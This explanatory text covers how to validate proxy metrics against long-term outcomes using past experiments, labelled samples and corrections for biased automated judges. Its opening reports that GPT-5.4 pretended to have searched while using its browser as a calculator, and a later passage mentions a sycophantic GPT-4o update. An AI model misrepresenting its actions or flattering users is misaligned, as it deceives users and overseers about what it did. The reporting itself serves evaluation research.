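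The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly.

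The comparison tests whether behaviour before launch predicts behaviour after it, but the same GPT-5-based graders measured both. If these graders overlook some form of deception in GPT-5 models, they will miss it in both the simulation and live traffic, and the forecast will look accurate.

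## Testing a proxy against past experiments

A company that has run randomised experiments for years may already have evidence on whether raising its proxy improves the outcome. Each experiment that measured both shows how a deliberate change affected them. These results are evidence about the causal claim, which a correlation across users cannot support. Medical statisticians validate surrogates this way, as in the comparison of 12 breast cancer trials.

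### Comparing treatment effects

The analyst collects the past experiments in which the company measured both the proxy and the outcome, and calculates each experiment's treatment effect on both. The analyst then plots each experiment as a point, with the effect on the proxy on the horizontal axis and the effect on the outcome on the vertical axis, and fits a line through the points. An experiment that compares several new versions with the old one has several *arms*, and each arm is plotted as a separate point.

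Suppose the company with the support assistant has run five experiments in which it also followed up with enough customers to measure the share of problems solved. All figures are in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on containment | Effect on problems solved | Prediction from the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better search of help pages | +4 | +2 | +2.4 |
| Clearer answers | +2 | +1 | +1.1 |
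| Cheaper model | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Access to order records | +3 | +2 | +1.5 |
| Stricter refusal rules | −2 | −1 | −1.6 |

The slope of the line is 0.57, so each extra point of containment goes with 0.57 more points of solved problems. The fit (R²) is 0.96, so the line accounts for 96% of the variation in outcome effects. Sign agreement is five out of five. To find the error on held-out experiments, the analyst leaves out one experiment at a time, fits the line to the other four and predicts the missing effect. These predictions miss by 0.43 points on average. The line fitted to all five misses by only 0.24, but that understates the error on new experiments because the analyst fitted the line to those same five points.

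Good sign agreement is enough if a company only wants to know whether to launch. If it has to weigh the gain against a cost, it also needs a reliable slope and a small held-out error.

### Meta's nonpayment model

A financial risk team at Meta had to wait more than 60 days to learn how an experiment had affected revenue minus unpaid bills. The team wanted to judge experiments sooner, using a model it had trained to predict the final figure. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this proxy on 22 past experiments with 27 arms.

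The proxy predicted outcomes for individual units imprecisely, but treatment effects on the proxy and the outcome agreed much better, with a slope of 0.98 and a fit of 0.82. The proxy and the outcome moved in the same direction in 23 of the 27 arms (85%). The scatter around the line was about what sampling noise would produce (p = 0.60), so there was no sign that the relation differed between arms.

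The proxy nevertheless failed the held-out test. Its predictions for arms left out of the fit were off by 0.84 on average, about twice the median arm's standard error of 0.41. Darmon and colleagues attribute the errors to noise in the 60-day outcome rather than an unstable relation between the proxy and that outcome. That is plausible, but normally distributed noise produces an average error of only about 0.8 standard errors, so noise can account for the errors only if some arms were much noisier than the median arm.

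Meta therefore approved the proxy only for judging the direction of an effect. Teams use its sign to decide whether to go ahead, apply a further adjustment when they need a range for the effect, and wait for the mature figure when the exact size matters. The proxy is now used in about 300 experiments a year.

This seems a sensible reading of the results, though the evidence for direction is thinner than 85% suggests. Even if the 27 arms were independent, the 95% confidence interval for sign agreement would run from about 66% to 96%. The 85% also adds little to the fit. For normally distributed effects centred on zero, a correlation of r implies sign agreement of

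1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which is 86% for r = √0.82. Finally, Meta perturbed the published percentages, counts and per-arm statistics to protect confidential data. Darmon and colleagues state that the relative magnitudes and qualitative conclusions survive, but outsiders cannot use the figures to check the decision.

### How shared noise creates a false relation

Analysts usually estimate a change's effects on the proxy and on the outcome from the same users, which can make a worthless proxy look good. In the news app, heavy users both click more and stay longer, and random assignment never balances the groups perfectly. When the treated group happens to get a few more heavy users, clicks and retention both look better there, and when it gets fewer, both look worse. Across many experiments, the estimated effects on clicks and retention are therefore correlated, even if none of the changes did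 anything.

In symbols, let x and y be a change's true effects on proxy and outcome, and let the measured effects be x̂ = x + e and ŷ = y + f, where e and f are sampling errors. Then

Cov(x̂, ŷ) = Cov(x, y) + Cov(e, f).

The analyst wants to estimate the first term on the right. The second term comes from the shared users. It shrinks as each experiment gets larger but not as the number of experiments grows, so adding more small experiments makes the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

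Correlated noise can make a proxy appear to track the long-term outcome much more closely than it does. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with 1,500 synthetic tests in which the true effects on the proxy and the outcome correlate at 0.2. The noise has twice the variance of the true effects and correlates at 0.7, so the measured effects should correlate at (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/3, or about 0.53. The paper describes this example as exaggerated, but in its collection of real tests from a recommendation system, the noise in many proxies correlated with the noise in the long-term outcome at about 0.6.

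Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, found the same distortion at Netflix. They reduced each of 96 treatment-control comparisons to a smaller random sample. With one million users per experiment, the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. The treatments were the same at both sample sizes, so the extra steepness came from noise.

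An analyst can expose the problem by running placebo experiments, which randomly reshuffle which users count as treated and so remove any real effect. If the points still line up, shared noise is producing the pattern, and the original chart needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

Splitting each experiment removes the false relation. The analyst divides the users at random into two halves, then measures the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. The errors now come from different people and are unrelated, so

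Cov(x̂₁, ŷ₂) = Cov(x, y),

where the subscripts mark the halves. To get the slope, the analyst divides by Cov(x̂₁, x̂₂), the covariance of the proxy's effects in the two halves. Dividing by the ordinary variance of x̂₁ would make the slope too shallow, because that variance includes noise. The price of splitting is precision, since each estimate uses half the users.

Bibaut and colleagues avoid this drawback by estimating the noise covariance from user-level data and subtracting it. The correction reduced the median bias in the covariance by about 63%, but they measured that bias against their own corrected estimate from the full-size experiments.

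The same noise affects backtests of launch rules. Suppose an analyst applies the rule "launch if the proxy rises significantly" to old experiments and adds up the outcome effects of the launched changes. If the proxy and the outcome are measured on the same users, the same chance variation can trigger a launch and inflate its apparent gain. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, calculated what would happen in an archive of 262 experiments from a consumer platform if no change had any effect. For the median of 69 candidate proxies, the launched changes would still seem to improve the outcome by 0.83 standard errors. This false gain disappeared when the launch decision was based on one set of users and the outcome was measured on another.

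*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared its existing proxy with a new one by backtesting launch rules on 123 past tests. The new proxy did better. Netflix adopted it and had since computed it for 257 tests by the time the paper was written.

### Choosing among candidate proxies

A team often has dozens of possible proxies. A proxy that never moves is no use for making decisions, but a sensitive one may respond to the wrong things. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared the sensitivity and proxy scores of three metrics, using 307 tests of a recommendation system. *Sensitivity* is the share of tests in which a metric moved significantly. The *proxy score* is the number of tests in which the metric and the long-term outcome both moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved significantly in opposite directions,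 scaled. A higher score is better.

| Metric | Sensitivity | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 |
| Auxiliary metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 |
| Auxiliary metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 |
| Weighted combination | 0.181 | 0.666 |

Metric 2 moved about six times as often as metric 1 but had a much lower proxy score. The combination had the best score and kept about half of metric 2's sensitivity.

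To weigh alignment against noise, Tripuraneni and colleagues define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its *measured* effect and the *true* effect on the outcome. This equals

quality = ρ / √(1 + N/V),

where ρ is the correlation between the true effects on proxy and outcome, N is the variance of the noise in the proxy's measured effect, and V is the variance of its true effects across experiments. N falls in proportion to the number of users, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment.

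Suppose proxy A has ρ = 0.9 but is noisy, with N/V = 8 in a test with one million users. Proxy B has ρ = 0.5 and N/V = 0.25. Their qualities are 0.30 and 0.45, so B is better. With 16 million users, N/V falls to 0.5 for A and about 0.02 for B. The qualities are now 0.73 and 0.50, so A is better. An audit that approves one proxy for tests of every size can therefore be wrong for many of them.

Sometimes a team can measure the outcome during the experiment, but too imprecisely to rely on it alone. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) studies this situation in 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms. The outcome was a measure the paper calls plays, and the proxy was clicks, which come earlier and matter less to long-term engagement. Clicks moved significantly in about 60% of arms and plays in about 25%. Relative to noise, clicks were about six times as sensitive.

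Chou calculated the weights on the two metrics that would maximize the expected gain in plays. Below about two million users per arm, all the weight went on clicks. At five million users, the usual size, clicks got 52% of the weight, and at 25 million users, plays got about 90%. At every size in this range, basing launch decisions on clicks alone gave better expected results than basing them on plays alone, because the plays figure was so noisy, and the blend beat both. These results come from a model with parameters from only 15 tests. The model assumes normally distributed effects, although the main conclusions also held in simulations with heavier tails.

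Larger tests can make reliance on a proxy riskier. In Chou's simulations of changes with no effect on the outcome, using the outcome metric led to a mistaken launch 5% of the time at any sample size. Using the proxy led to mistaken launches more often, and its error rate rose with sample size unless the proxy and outcome were perfectly aligned. If a change raises clicks but doesn't affect plays, a larger test is more likely to detect the rise in clicks and so lead to a mistaken launch.

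Analysts who rank many candidates face a further complication, because removing shared noise can make the ranking worse. Provenzano gives an example with two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True covariance with the outcome | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance from shared noise | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A is truly better. The correction shrinks the gap the analyst has to detect from 0.8 to 0.2, but the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. Ranking the two as reliably as before would take 16 times as many experiments.

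Ranking candidates by their uncorrected correlation works only if those with more shared noise also tend to be better aligned. They did in Provenzano's archive, where the rank correlation between shared noise and alignment was 0.65. In simulations modelled on that archive, the uncorrected correlation put pairs of candidates in the right order 82% of the time, compared with 64% for a method that removed all the shared noise. But most of the 69 candidates were combinations of the same 14 metrics. Among those 14 alone, the rank correlation was 0.50, with a confidence interval that included zero. Candidates with more shared noise can also be worse aligned, as with the news app's sensational headlines. An analyst who wants the size of an effect should remove the shared noise. For ranking candidates, split experiments are worth using to check whether the noise improves or distorts the ranking.

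For the median candidate, the archive's 262 experiments amounted to about ten experiments' worth of evidence. This is because a regression line depends mostly on the points far from the average, and a few experiments had far larger effects than the others. An auditor should refit the line without the most influential experiments and see whether the conclusion changes.

### The surrogate index

A single early metric may not capture enough of the long-term outcome, so Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed the *surrogate index*, which combines several. The analyst trains a model on data from earlier users to predict the long-term outcome from short-term measures, such as visits and purchases in the first two weeks. The model then predicts the outcome for each user in a new experiment, and the difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

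The method needs strong assumptions. Given the short-term measures and the user's background, the expected outcome must be the same with and without the treatment, which is an average version of Prentice's second premise. The relation that the model learned from earlier users must also hold for the new ones. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, shows that it isn't enough for the treatment to work entirely through the short-term measure. Let T be 1 for treated users and 0 for others, let U be a user's unmeasured interest, and suppose

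S = T + U and Y = S + U.

The treatment affects Y only by raising S by 1, which raises Y by 1. But among earlier, untreated users, S equals U, so Y equals 2S. A model trained on those users' data predicts that the treatment will raise Y by 2, twice the true effect.

Chen compared seven estimators in simulations and on public data, including a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. When its assumptions held, the surrogate index gave much more precise estimates than the available outcomes alone. The assumptions did not hold in the marketing experiment, where the index was off by 24.9% and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic test that compared the index with a more robust estimate flagged a problem in only 11% of random splits of the data.

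Larger samples make such a violation easier to detect, but they also narrow the intervals, so smaller violations become harmful. In one simulated design, Chen found a range of violations that made the intervals unreliable yet usually escaped detection. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 users shifted this range but did not eliminate it. Chen recommends correcting the predictions with the outcomes that have already arrived and keeping the index as a secondary check. However, with rare purchases and 30,000 users, the corrected estimate's nominal 95% intervals covered the truth only 85% of the time.

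*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Many of them also doubted that the assumptions hold on their platforms, because users with more free time are more active both now and later. The participants preferred to learn the relation from experiments where possible. They found it hard to beat a very simple surrogate, the short-run effect on the outcome metric itself. Another advantage of a simple measure is that staff can explain why it moved.

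### How often the long run reverses the short run

Most of the workshop's participants did not regard sign reversals between short-run and long-run effects as a common problem. They also thought the public literature overstates the problem because reversals make interesting reading. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

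This is informed judgement rather than a count, but it deserves weight because it comes from people who have seen many unpublished experiments. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The participants also said reversals are more common in some areas, including aggressive charging in games, some pricing experiments, and changes to content quality. The best-documented cases they cite concern the quality of what users see.

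| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group, its "minimal integrity holdout" | After one month, higher activity on most metrics, with impressions up about 0.4% | After two years, lower overall activity |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
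| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their queries | Users came back less often |
| YouTube demoted videos classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and was above the holdout's |

In each case, users responded at once to the extra clickbait, the missing notifications or the poor search results, but took months to change how much they used the service. A team that judged these changes by early activity would have weakened Facebook's quality rules and kept promoting trashy videos. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may have a similar problem when a company adjusts the model or its system prompt. The sycophantic GPT-4o update may be an example.

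Effects can also keep their sign but change greatly in size. A Pinterest experiment with notification badges raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. At Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and one year. Agreement on direction therefore doesn't justify using the early figure in a cost-benefit calculation.

The largest public test of decisions based on short-run data comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 arms from tests of personalisation algorithms. They used 14 days of data to predict each arm's effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion (positive, negative or not significant) about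 95% of the time.

That figure should be compared with a baseline of about 79%. That share of the 63-day results was not significant, so a rule that called every arm inconclusive would have agreed that often without using any data. The results for launches are more informative. Of the arms that the 14-day index would have selected for launch, 79% had a significantly positive effect at 63 days. The index would have selected 65% of all arms with such an effect and none with a significantly negative one.

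Zhang and colleagues argue that faster tests make up for the improvements a proxy misses. With a proxy that has 65% recall, a company needs about 53% more tests to find as many good changes, but shortening each test from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the old ones.

The absence of harmful launches is reassuring for Netflix, but the design makes it easier for the 14-day and 63-day figures to agree. The first 14 days are part of the 63-day average, and both figures come from the same members, so they share noise. Facebook's holdout group was still more active than normal after one month, so even a two-month outcome may be too early to reveal some reversals.

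### Segments, and a rule that always launches

A proxy can show the correct sign for a treatment's effect overall but the wrong sign in some segments of users. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) offers a tool that looks for such segments. It calls a segment *fragile* in an experiment if the proxy's effect there has the opposite sign to the outcome's effect across all users. The tool combines the share of fragile cases, sign agreement, and the correlation between treatment effects into a reliability score from 0 to 1.

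Breaking results down by segment is a good idea, but this definition can flag the wrong segments. In the earlier example, the assistant became faster with simple requests and worse with complicated ones, so the overall outcome fell. For users with simple requests, the proxy and the outcome both rose, so the proxy was right. PROXIMA would still call that segment fragile, because its proxy rose while the overall outcome fell. It would not flag the users with complicated requests, who were harmed. A better check compares the proxy and the outcome within the same segment, if that segment has enough outcomes to measure.

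Amudala tested the tool on 80 simulated experiments. Fifty came from Criteo, an advertising dataset with 14 million observations, and 30 from KuaiRec, a video recommendation dataset with 7,176 users. Decisions based on the best proxy agreed, on average, 98.4% of the time with those of an *oracle*, a rule that has access to the long-term result.

| | Criteo | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated changes | 50 | 30 |
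| Launched by the oracle | 50 | 29 |
| Launched by the best proxy | 50 | 30 |
| Agreement between proxy and oracle | 100% | 96.7% |
| Agreement between "always launch" and oracle | 100% | 96.7% |

Following the best proxy meant launching all 80 changes, including the only one that was bad for the outcome. A rule of always launching would do exactly as well, so the headline result is no evidence that the proxy can distinguish good changes from bad ones. One Criteo proxy also matched the oracle's decision every time, even though effects on the proxy had a slightly negative correlation (−0.16) with effects on the outcome. Another had the wrong sign in all 50 experiments and received the lowest score, but reversing its sign would have made it right every time.

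The Criteo experiments are also random slices of a single advertising trial. Every slice tests the same treatment, so the true effects barely differ, and almost all the variation in measured effects is noise. The best proxy's correlation of 0.42 with the outcome is therefore mostly the false relation that a placebo test would expose. Amudala acknowledges that random slices don't capture the variety of real experiments.

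Fragility was 13% on Criteo and 68% on KuaiRec. Amudala attributes the difference to recommendations affecting different users differently, but noise probably contributes too. If the 30 KuaiRec experiments do not share users, each of the five segments in an experiment has only about 48 people, and signs flip easily in such small groups. Noise alone would push the rate towards 50%, so 68% suggests there is also a systematic cause. The tool does not correct for testing many segments.

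An auditor should compare the proxy's sign agreement with the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the proxy, such as always launching or never launching. It also helps to report agreement separately for changes that improved the outcome and changes that harmed it. If the archive contains almost no harmful changes, the figure for those changes will be too uncertain to use, however many experiments the archive has in total.

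### What past experiments cannot show

Archives of long experiments often lack harmful changes. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually stop ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large, good or bad, and are especially quick to end the clearly bad ones. They tend to reserve long holdouts for the most important launches. Staff may also extend an experiment because they know something the metrics do not capture.

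Suppose a proxy has the right sign for 95% of good changes but only 50% of bad ones. In an archive with 95 good changes and five bad ones, sign agreement is about 93%. If half of the team's new ideas are bad, sign agreement on those ideas will be only 72.5%. To notice the problem in the archive, the team would have to look at the five bad changes separately, and five are too few to confirm it.

The workshop's participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for experiments of the same class, so a relation learned from notification tests may not hold in a ranking test. One participant described how a team can also break the relation by exploiting it. Past experiments might show that engagement at day 7 predicts engagement at day 60. If the team then sends a notification every seven days, it will raise the day-7 figure without giving users any new reason to stay.

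The same could happen with the five support experiments. Suppose the company now hides the button for reaching an employee, and containment rises by six points. The fitted line predicts that solved problems will rise by 3.4 points, but none of the five earlier changes worked by keeping customers away from staff, so the fit of 0.96 is not evidence that the line holds for this one. Before using the line, an auditor should check that the new change raises the proxy in the same way as the old ones did, and that its effect on the proxy lies within the range already observed. Hiding the button fails the first check, and it also fails the second because the largest earlier rise was four points.

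An operator can fill some of these gaps by running more long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues report that a few are enough to test a surrogate, although building one from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the surrogate has components. Choosing some of the long experiments at random, before anyone sees early results, would prevent the selection that distorts the ordinary archive. The operator will still have to stop any change that is plainly hurting people, so there will still be the least evidence about the most harmful changes.

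## Testing a proxy against a labelled sample

An auditor cannot use past experiments to validate a proxy if nobody measured the outcome in them, which is common when only an expert can establish it. A classifier can score every message on a platform for signs of fraud, and an automated judge can grade every support chat, but specialists have time to check only a few hundred or a few thousand cases. These cases are the *labelled sample*. For each one, the operator has both the proxy and a trusted measure of the outcome. If the labelled cases resemble the rest, an auditor can use them to estimate the proxy's errors and often to correct them.

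### The four levels of proxymate

The Meta team that tested a nonpayment model on past experiments used proxymate, a framework and software package that Darmon and colleagues published in July 2026. Proxymate divides the audit of a proxy into four levels.

| Level | Question | Remedy if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the labelled cases resemble the whole population? | Reweight the labelled cases or collect more |
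| Unit | Does the proxy match the outcome case by case? | Recalibrate the scores or replace the proxy |
| Estimate | Does the proxy give the same overall answer as the outcome? | Correct the overall figure with the labelled sample |
| Domain | Does the relation hold in other periods, places or experiments? | Adjust for the error seen in past settings and widen the intervals |

The order matters because the unit and estimate checks rely on the labelled sample, so they can pass or fail for the wrong reason if that sample is unusual. The domain check tests transportability and needs data from several settings. The software displays a warning that its results are unreliable with fewer than five settings. Darmon and colleagues describe six uses of the framework at Meta, and in two of them the team rejected every candidate proxy.

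### Calibration, discrimination and aggregate bias

A classifier has good *discrimination* if it gives higher scores to cases with the outcome than to cases without it. The usual measure is the AUC. For a classifier that detects violations of a platform's rules, this is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A classifier has good *calibration* if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 30% of the items it scores at 30% are violations. *Aggregate bias* is the gap between the proxy's overall figure and the true one.

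Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are violations, so the true prevalence is 10%. Three imaginary classifiers score them.

| How the classifier scores items | Discrimination (AUC) | Calibration | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every item | None (0.50) | Perfect | 10% |
| 60% for violations, 40% for the rest | Perfect (1.00) | Poor | 42% |
| 2% for half the items, of which 8% are violations; 18% for the other half, of which 12% are violations | Weak (0.56) | Poor | 10% |

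The constant score of 10% gives the right prevalence but doesn't help decide which item to review first. The scores of 60% and 40% are ideal for ordering the reviews, but they overstate prevalence fourfold. The classifier in the last row is unbiased overall only because its errors in the two halves cancel, so its average will be wrong as soon as the mix of items changes.

An auditor can fix poor calibration by using the labels to learn how often each score is right, then adjusting the scores to match. In the second row, 60% becomes 100% and 40% becomes 0%. But Darmon and colleagues prove that recalibration cannot improve the AUC if it keeps the scores in the same order. A proxy with poor discrimination needs to be retrained or replaced.

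Good overall calibration can also hide errors in particular groups, as when a judge overrates long answers and underrates short ones by the same amount. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats many known biases of automated judges as errors of this kind. For example, it treats a judge's preference for answers from its own model family as overconfidence about those answers. The paper's method adjusts a judge's scores to limit such errors in many groups at once. In the paper's tests, this reduced errors even in groups the researchers had not specified, and the judge became better at predicting which answers people preferred.

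### Labels from a review queue

Labels often come from a review queue, because experts are already working through it, and such queues contain far more suspicious items than ordinary traffic does. Suppose that a classifier flags 2% of all traffic, but flagged items make up half of the queue. Experts find violations in 60% of the flagged items and 2% of the unflagged ones. Prevalence is then

in the queue: 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 2% = 31%

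in all traffic: 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 2% = 3.2%.

Every expert verdict may be correct, and yet the queue overstates the problem almost tenfold.

*Reweighting* removes this error by weighting each labelled case by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample. A flagged item gets a weight of 0.02 ÷ 0.50 = 0.04, and an unflagged item gets a weight of 0.98 ÷ 0.50 = 1.96. The weighted share of violations is 3.2%.

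Testing on the queue also makes the classifier look much better than it is. Among 1,000 queue items, experts find 300 violations in the flagged half and 10 in the unflagged half, so the classifier flags 300 of 310 violations, or 97%. But 100,000 items of ordinary traffic contain 1,200 violations among the 2,000 flagged items and 1,960 among the 98,000 unflagged ones, so the classifier flags only 1,200 of 3,160 violations, or 38%.

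Reweighting has a cost in precision. With 1,000 labels from the queue, the ten violations among unflagged items account for 62% of the estimated prevalence, and the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 4.4%. Statisticians summarise the loss with the *effective sample size*,

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights),

which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would carry the same information. Here it is about 520.

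The weights in this example are correct only if the unflagged items in the queue are typical of unflagged traffic. If users' complaints brought them there, a larger share of them will be violations, and weighting by the flag cannot fix that. An operator who doesn't know how cases entered the sample has to estimate weights from recorded characteristics, and must assume that labelled and unlabelled cases with the same characteristics have the same outcomes on average. Weighting also cannot account for kinds of cases that never enter the queue.

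An auditor can oversample hard cases if they set each case's chance of selection and weight the results to correct for it. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of language models for finance, had two automated judges grade 3,000 responses, and the judges disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 of the cases on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. With the two groups weighted by their frequency among the 3,000 responses, the better judge matched the researcher on 91.4% of verdicts. Without weights, the figure would have been about 77%, because half of the labelled cases were disagreements, the hardest cases.

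### Prediction-powered inference

Once the labelled sample is representative, the simplest estimate of the outcome is the average of the expert labels. That ignores the proxy's scores for all the other cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources:

corrected estimate = proxy on all cases + (experts on labelled cases − proxy on labelled cases).

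Suppose a classifier estimates the overall share of violations at 14%. In the labelled sample, experts find a share of 8%, while the classifier estimates 11%. The classifier overstates the share in the sample by three percentage points, so the corrected overall estimate is 14 + (8 − 11) = 11%.

The method requires no assumption about how the proxy works, but the labelled sample must be representative or correctly reweighted. Without weights, the review queue gives an impossible violation rate. The classifier flags 2% of all traffic and 50% of the queue, and experts find violations in 31% of the queue, so the formula gives 2 + (31 − 50) = −17%. With the weights, it gives 2 + (3.2 − 2) = 3.2%.

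The auditor can partly check this premise by comparing the proxy's scores in the labelled sample with its scores overall. In the 14% example, the classifier's rate was 11% in the sample and 14% overall. A gap of three points could easily arise by chance with 200 labels, but with 2,000 it would be nearly four standard errors, and the auditor should suspect that the sample is unusual.

Suppose experts label 200 cases. They and the classifier both mark 14 cases as violations, the classifier alone marks eight more, and the experts alone mark two more. If the unlabelled population is very large, the corrected estimate of the violation rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the expert labels alone. Getting the same precision without the classifier would take about 300 labels.

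The correction is itself an estimate, so it adds error of its own. Darmon and colleagues prove that it reduces the mean squared error only if

|bias of the proxy| > σ/√n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between expert label and proxy, and n is the number of labels. In the example the threshold is 1.6 points. If the classifier's true bias were one point instead of three, correcting it would make the estimate worse on average until the team had about 490 labels. If the proxy were unbiased, correcting it would always add error.

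This result is a reason not to correct every proxy automatically, but it is hard to apply because the true bias is unknown. The standard error of the estimated bias equals the threshold. A small sample may therefore fail to reveal a real bias, and an auditor who skips the correction will report a narrow interval that may be centred on the wrong figure. If the decision depends on a valid interval, the wider corrected one is usually safer.

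A very noisy proxy causes a different problem, since adding it can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the proxy an adjustable weight λ:

experts on labelled cases + λ × (proxy on all cases − proxy on labelled cases).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the proxy. In the example, a λ of about 0.63 gives the most precise estimate, which is 9.9% with a standard error of 1.3 points.

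### Scam prevalence at Meta

Meta rejected every candidate proxy in two applications, one of which concerned scams on a messaging platform. The team wanted to know what share of more than a million accounts were scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of them, but these came from a review queue with too many flagged accounts and too few harmless ones to be representative. The team tested three proxies that could cover more accounts: a scaled-up form of human review (Proxy A) and two classifiers built on language models (Proxies B and C).

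The representativeness checks gave mixed results. For Proxy A, the average characteristics of the labelled accounts were within the accepted range of the population's, but the weights varied so much that the effective sample size was too low. The labels mainly covered a small region of the population, so reweighting could not fully make up for the missing cases.

At the unit level, Proxy A agreed strongly with the experts in the unweighted sample. After reweighting, its sensitivity was 17.3%, compared with 31.6% for Proxy B and 30.1% for Proxy C. *Sensitivity* here means the true positive rate, the share of the accounts experts call scams that the proxy also identifies. Darmon and colleagues report a sharp drop but do not give the unweighted rates, so the size of the drop is unknown. None of the proxies passed. As in the review-queue example, they did well on the flagged accounts that filled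 the sample and poorly on the wider population.

The overall estimates also disagreed.

| Method | Estimated share of scams |
|---|---|
| Expert labels, unweighted | 31.9% |
| Expert labels, reweighted | 3.0% |
| Proxy A, uncorrected | 13.9% |
| Proxy A, with prediction-powered correction | 10.7% |

The correction brought Proxy A closer to the reweighted expert figure but left it about 3.5 times as high, because the correction relied on a bias estimate from a sample that did not represent the population. A team that applied the correction without checking the sample would have reported 10.7%. Meta instead rejected all three proxies and began work on one that combines several signals.

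Darmon and colleagues call 3.0% the best available figure, but it and the three sensitivities depend on the same unstable weights that failed the check. Meta also altered the published numbers, as it did for the nonpayment model. The proxies can still be rejected without exact figures, because nobody could show that any of them worked outside the queue. Labelling a new random sample would resolve more than further adjustment. If the true share is about 3%, a sample of 1,000 accounts would estimate it with a standard error of about half a point, which is easily enough to rule out 10.7%.

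### When a judge favours one option

To estimate prevalence, an operator needs the proxy's total to be correct. Choosing between versions of a system requires the proxy's errors to be similar for each version. Suppose assistant A solves 70% of customers' problems and assistant B solves 66%. An automated judge overrates long answers, and B writes longer ones, so the judge puts A at 71% and B at 74%. With 100,000 scored chats for each assistant, the 95% interval for B's apparent lead is about 2.6 to 3.4 points. Scoring more chats would narrow this interval but wouldn't correct the judge's error. If the judge overrated both assistants by the same number of points, the measured difference between them would still be correct.

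Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that no analysis of the judge's scores alone can reliably identify the best option when the judge's bias may differ between options in unknown ways. Any pattern of scores could arise whether A or B is best, so a rule that uses only the scores will choose wrongly at least half the time in at least one of those cases. In their simulation of such a bias, a rule based on the judge alone never found the best option.

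Expert audits supply the missing information, but an operator who sends experts only the doubtful cases recreates the review-queue problem. Suppose the judge has scored 1,000 of B's chats, and experts are more likely to audit the low-scoring ones.

| Judge's score | Chats | Problem really solved | Chance of an audit | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 80% | 10% | 60 |
| 50% | 400 | 45% | 50% | 200 |

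The true rate is 66%, but only about 53% of the audited chats are solved. Correcting the judge's 74% by the average gap in the audited chats doesn't work either, because it gives 68%. The repair is to divide each audited gap by the chance that the chat had of being audited:

estimate = average of F + average of (A/π)(Y − F).

F is the judge's score, Y the expert's verdict, π the chance of an audit, and A is 1 for audited chats and 0 for the others. Each of the 60 audits in the top row counts ten times and each of the 200 in the bottom row counts twice. The correction is then

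[60 × 10 × (−0.10) + 200 × 2 × (−0.05)] ÷ 1,000 = −0.08,

which brings the judge's 74% down to the correct 66%. The same procedure brings A from 71% to 70%, and the operator chooses A.

This method combines reweighting with the prediction-powered correction. It works only if the operator records the chance of an audit when making each decision and never lets it fall to zero. Ao and colleagues recommend a minimum audit rate within each segment, such as each language or type of customer, because the average rate can look adequate even when experts see nothing from some segments. Above that minimum, audits are most useful where the gap between judge and expert varies most. If the squared gap averages 0.25 in one segment and 0.05 in another, the best policy audits the first about 2.2 times (√5) as often. In simulations, this approach cut the combined cost of judging and auditing by about half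 compared with auditing at a uniform rate.

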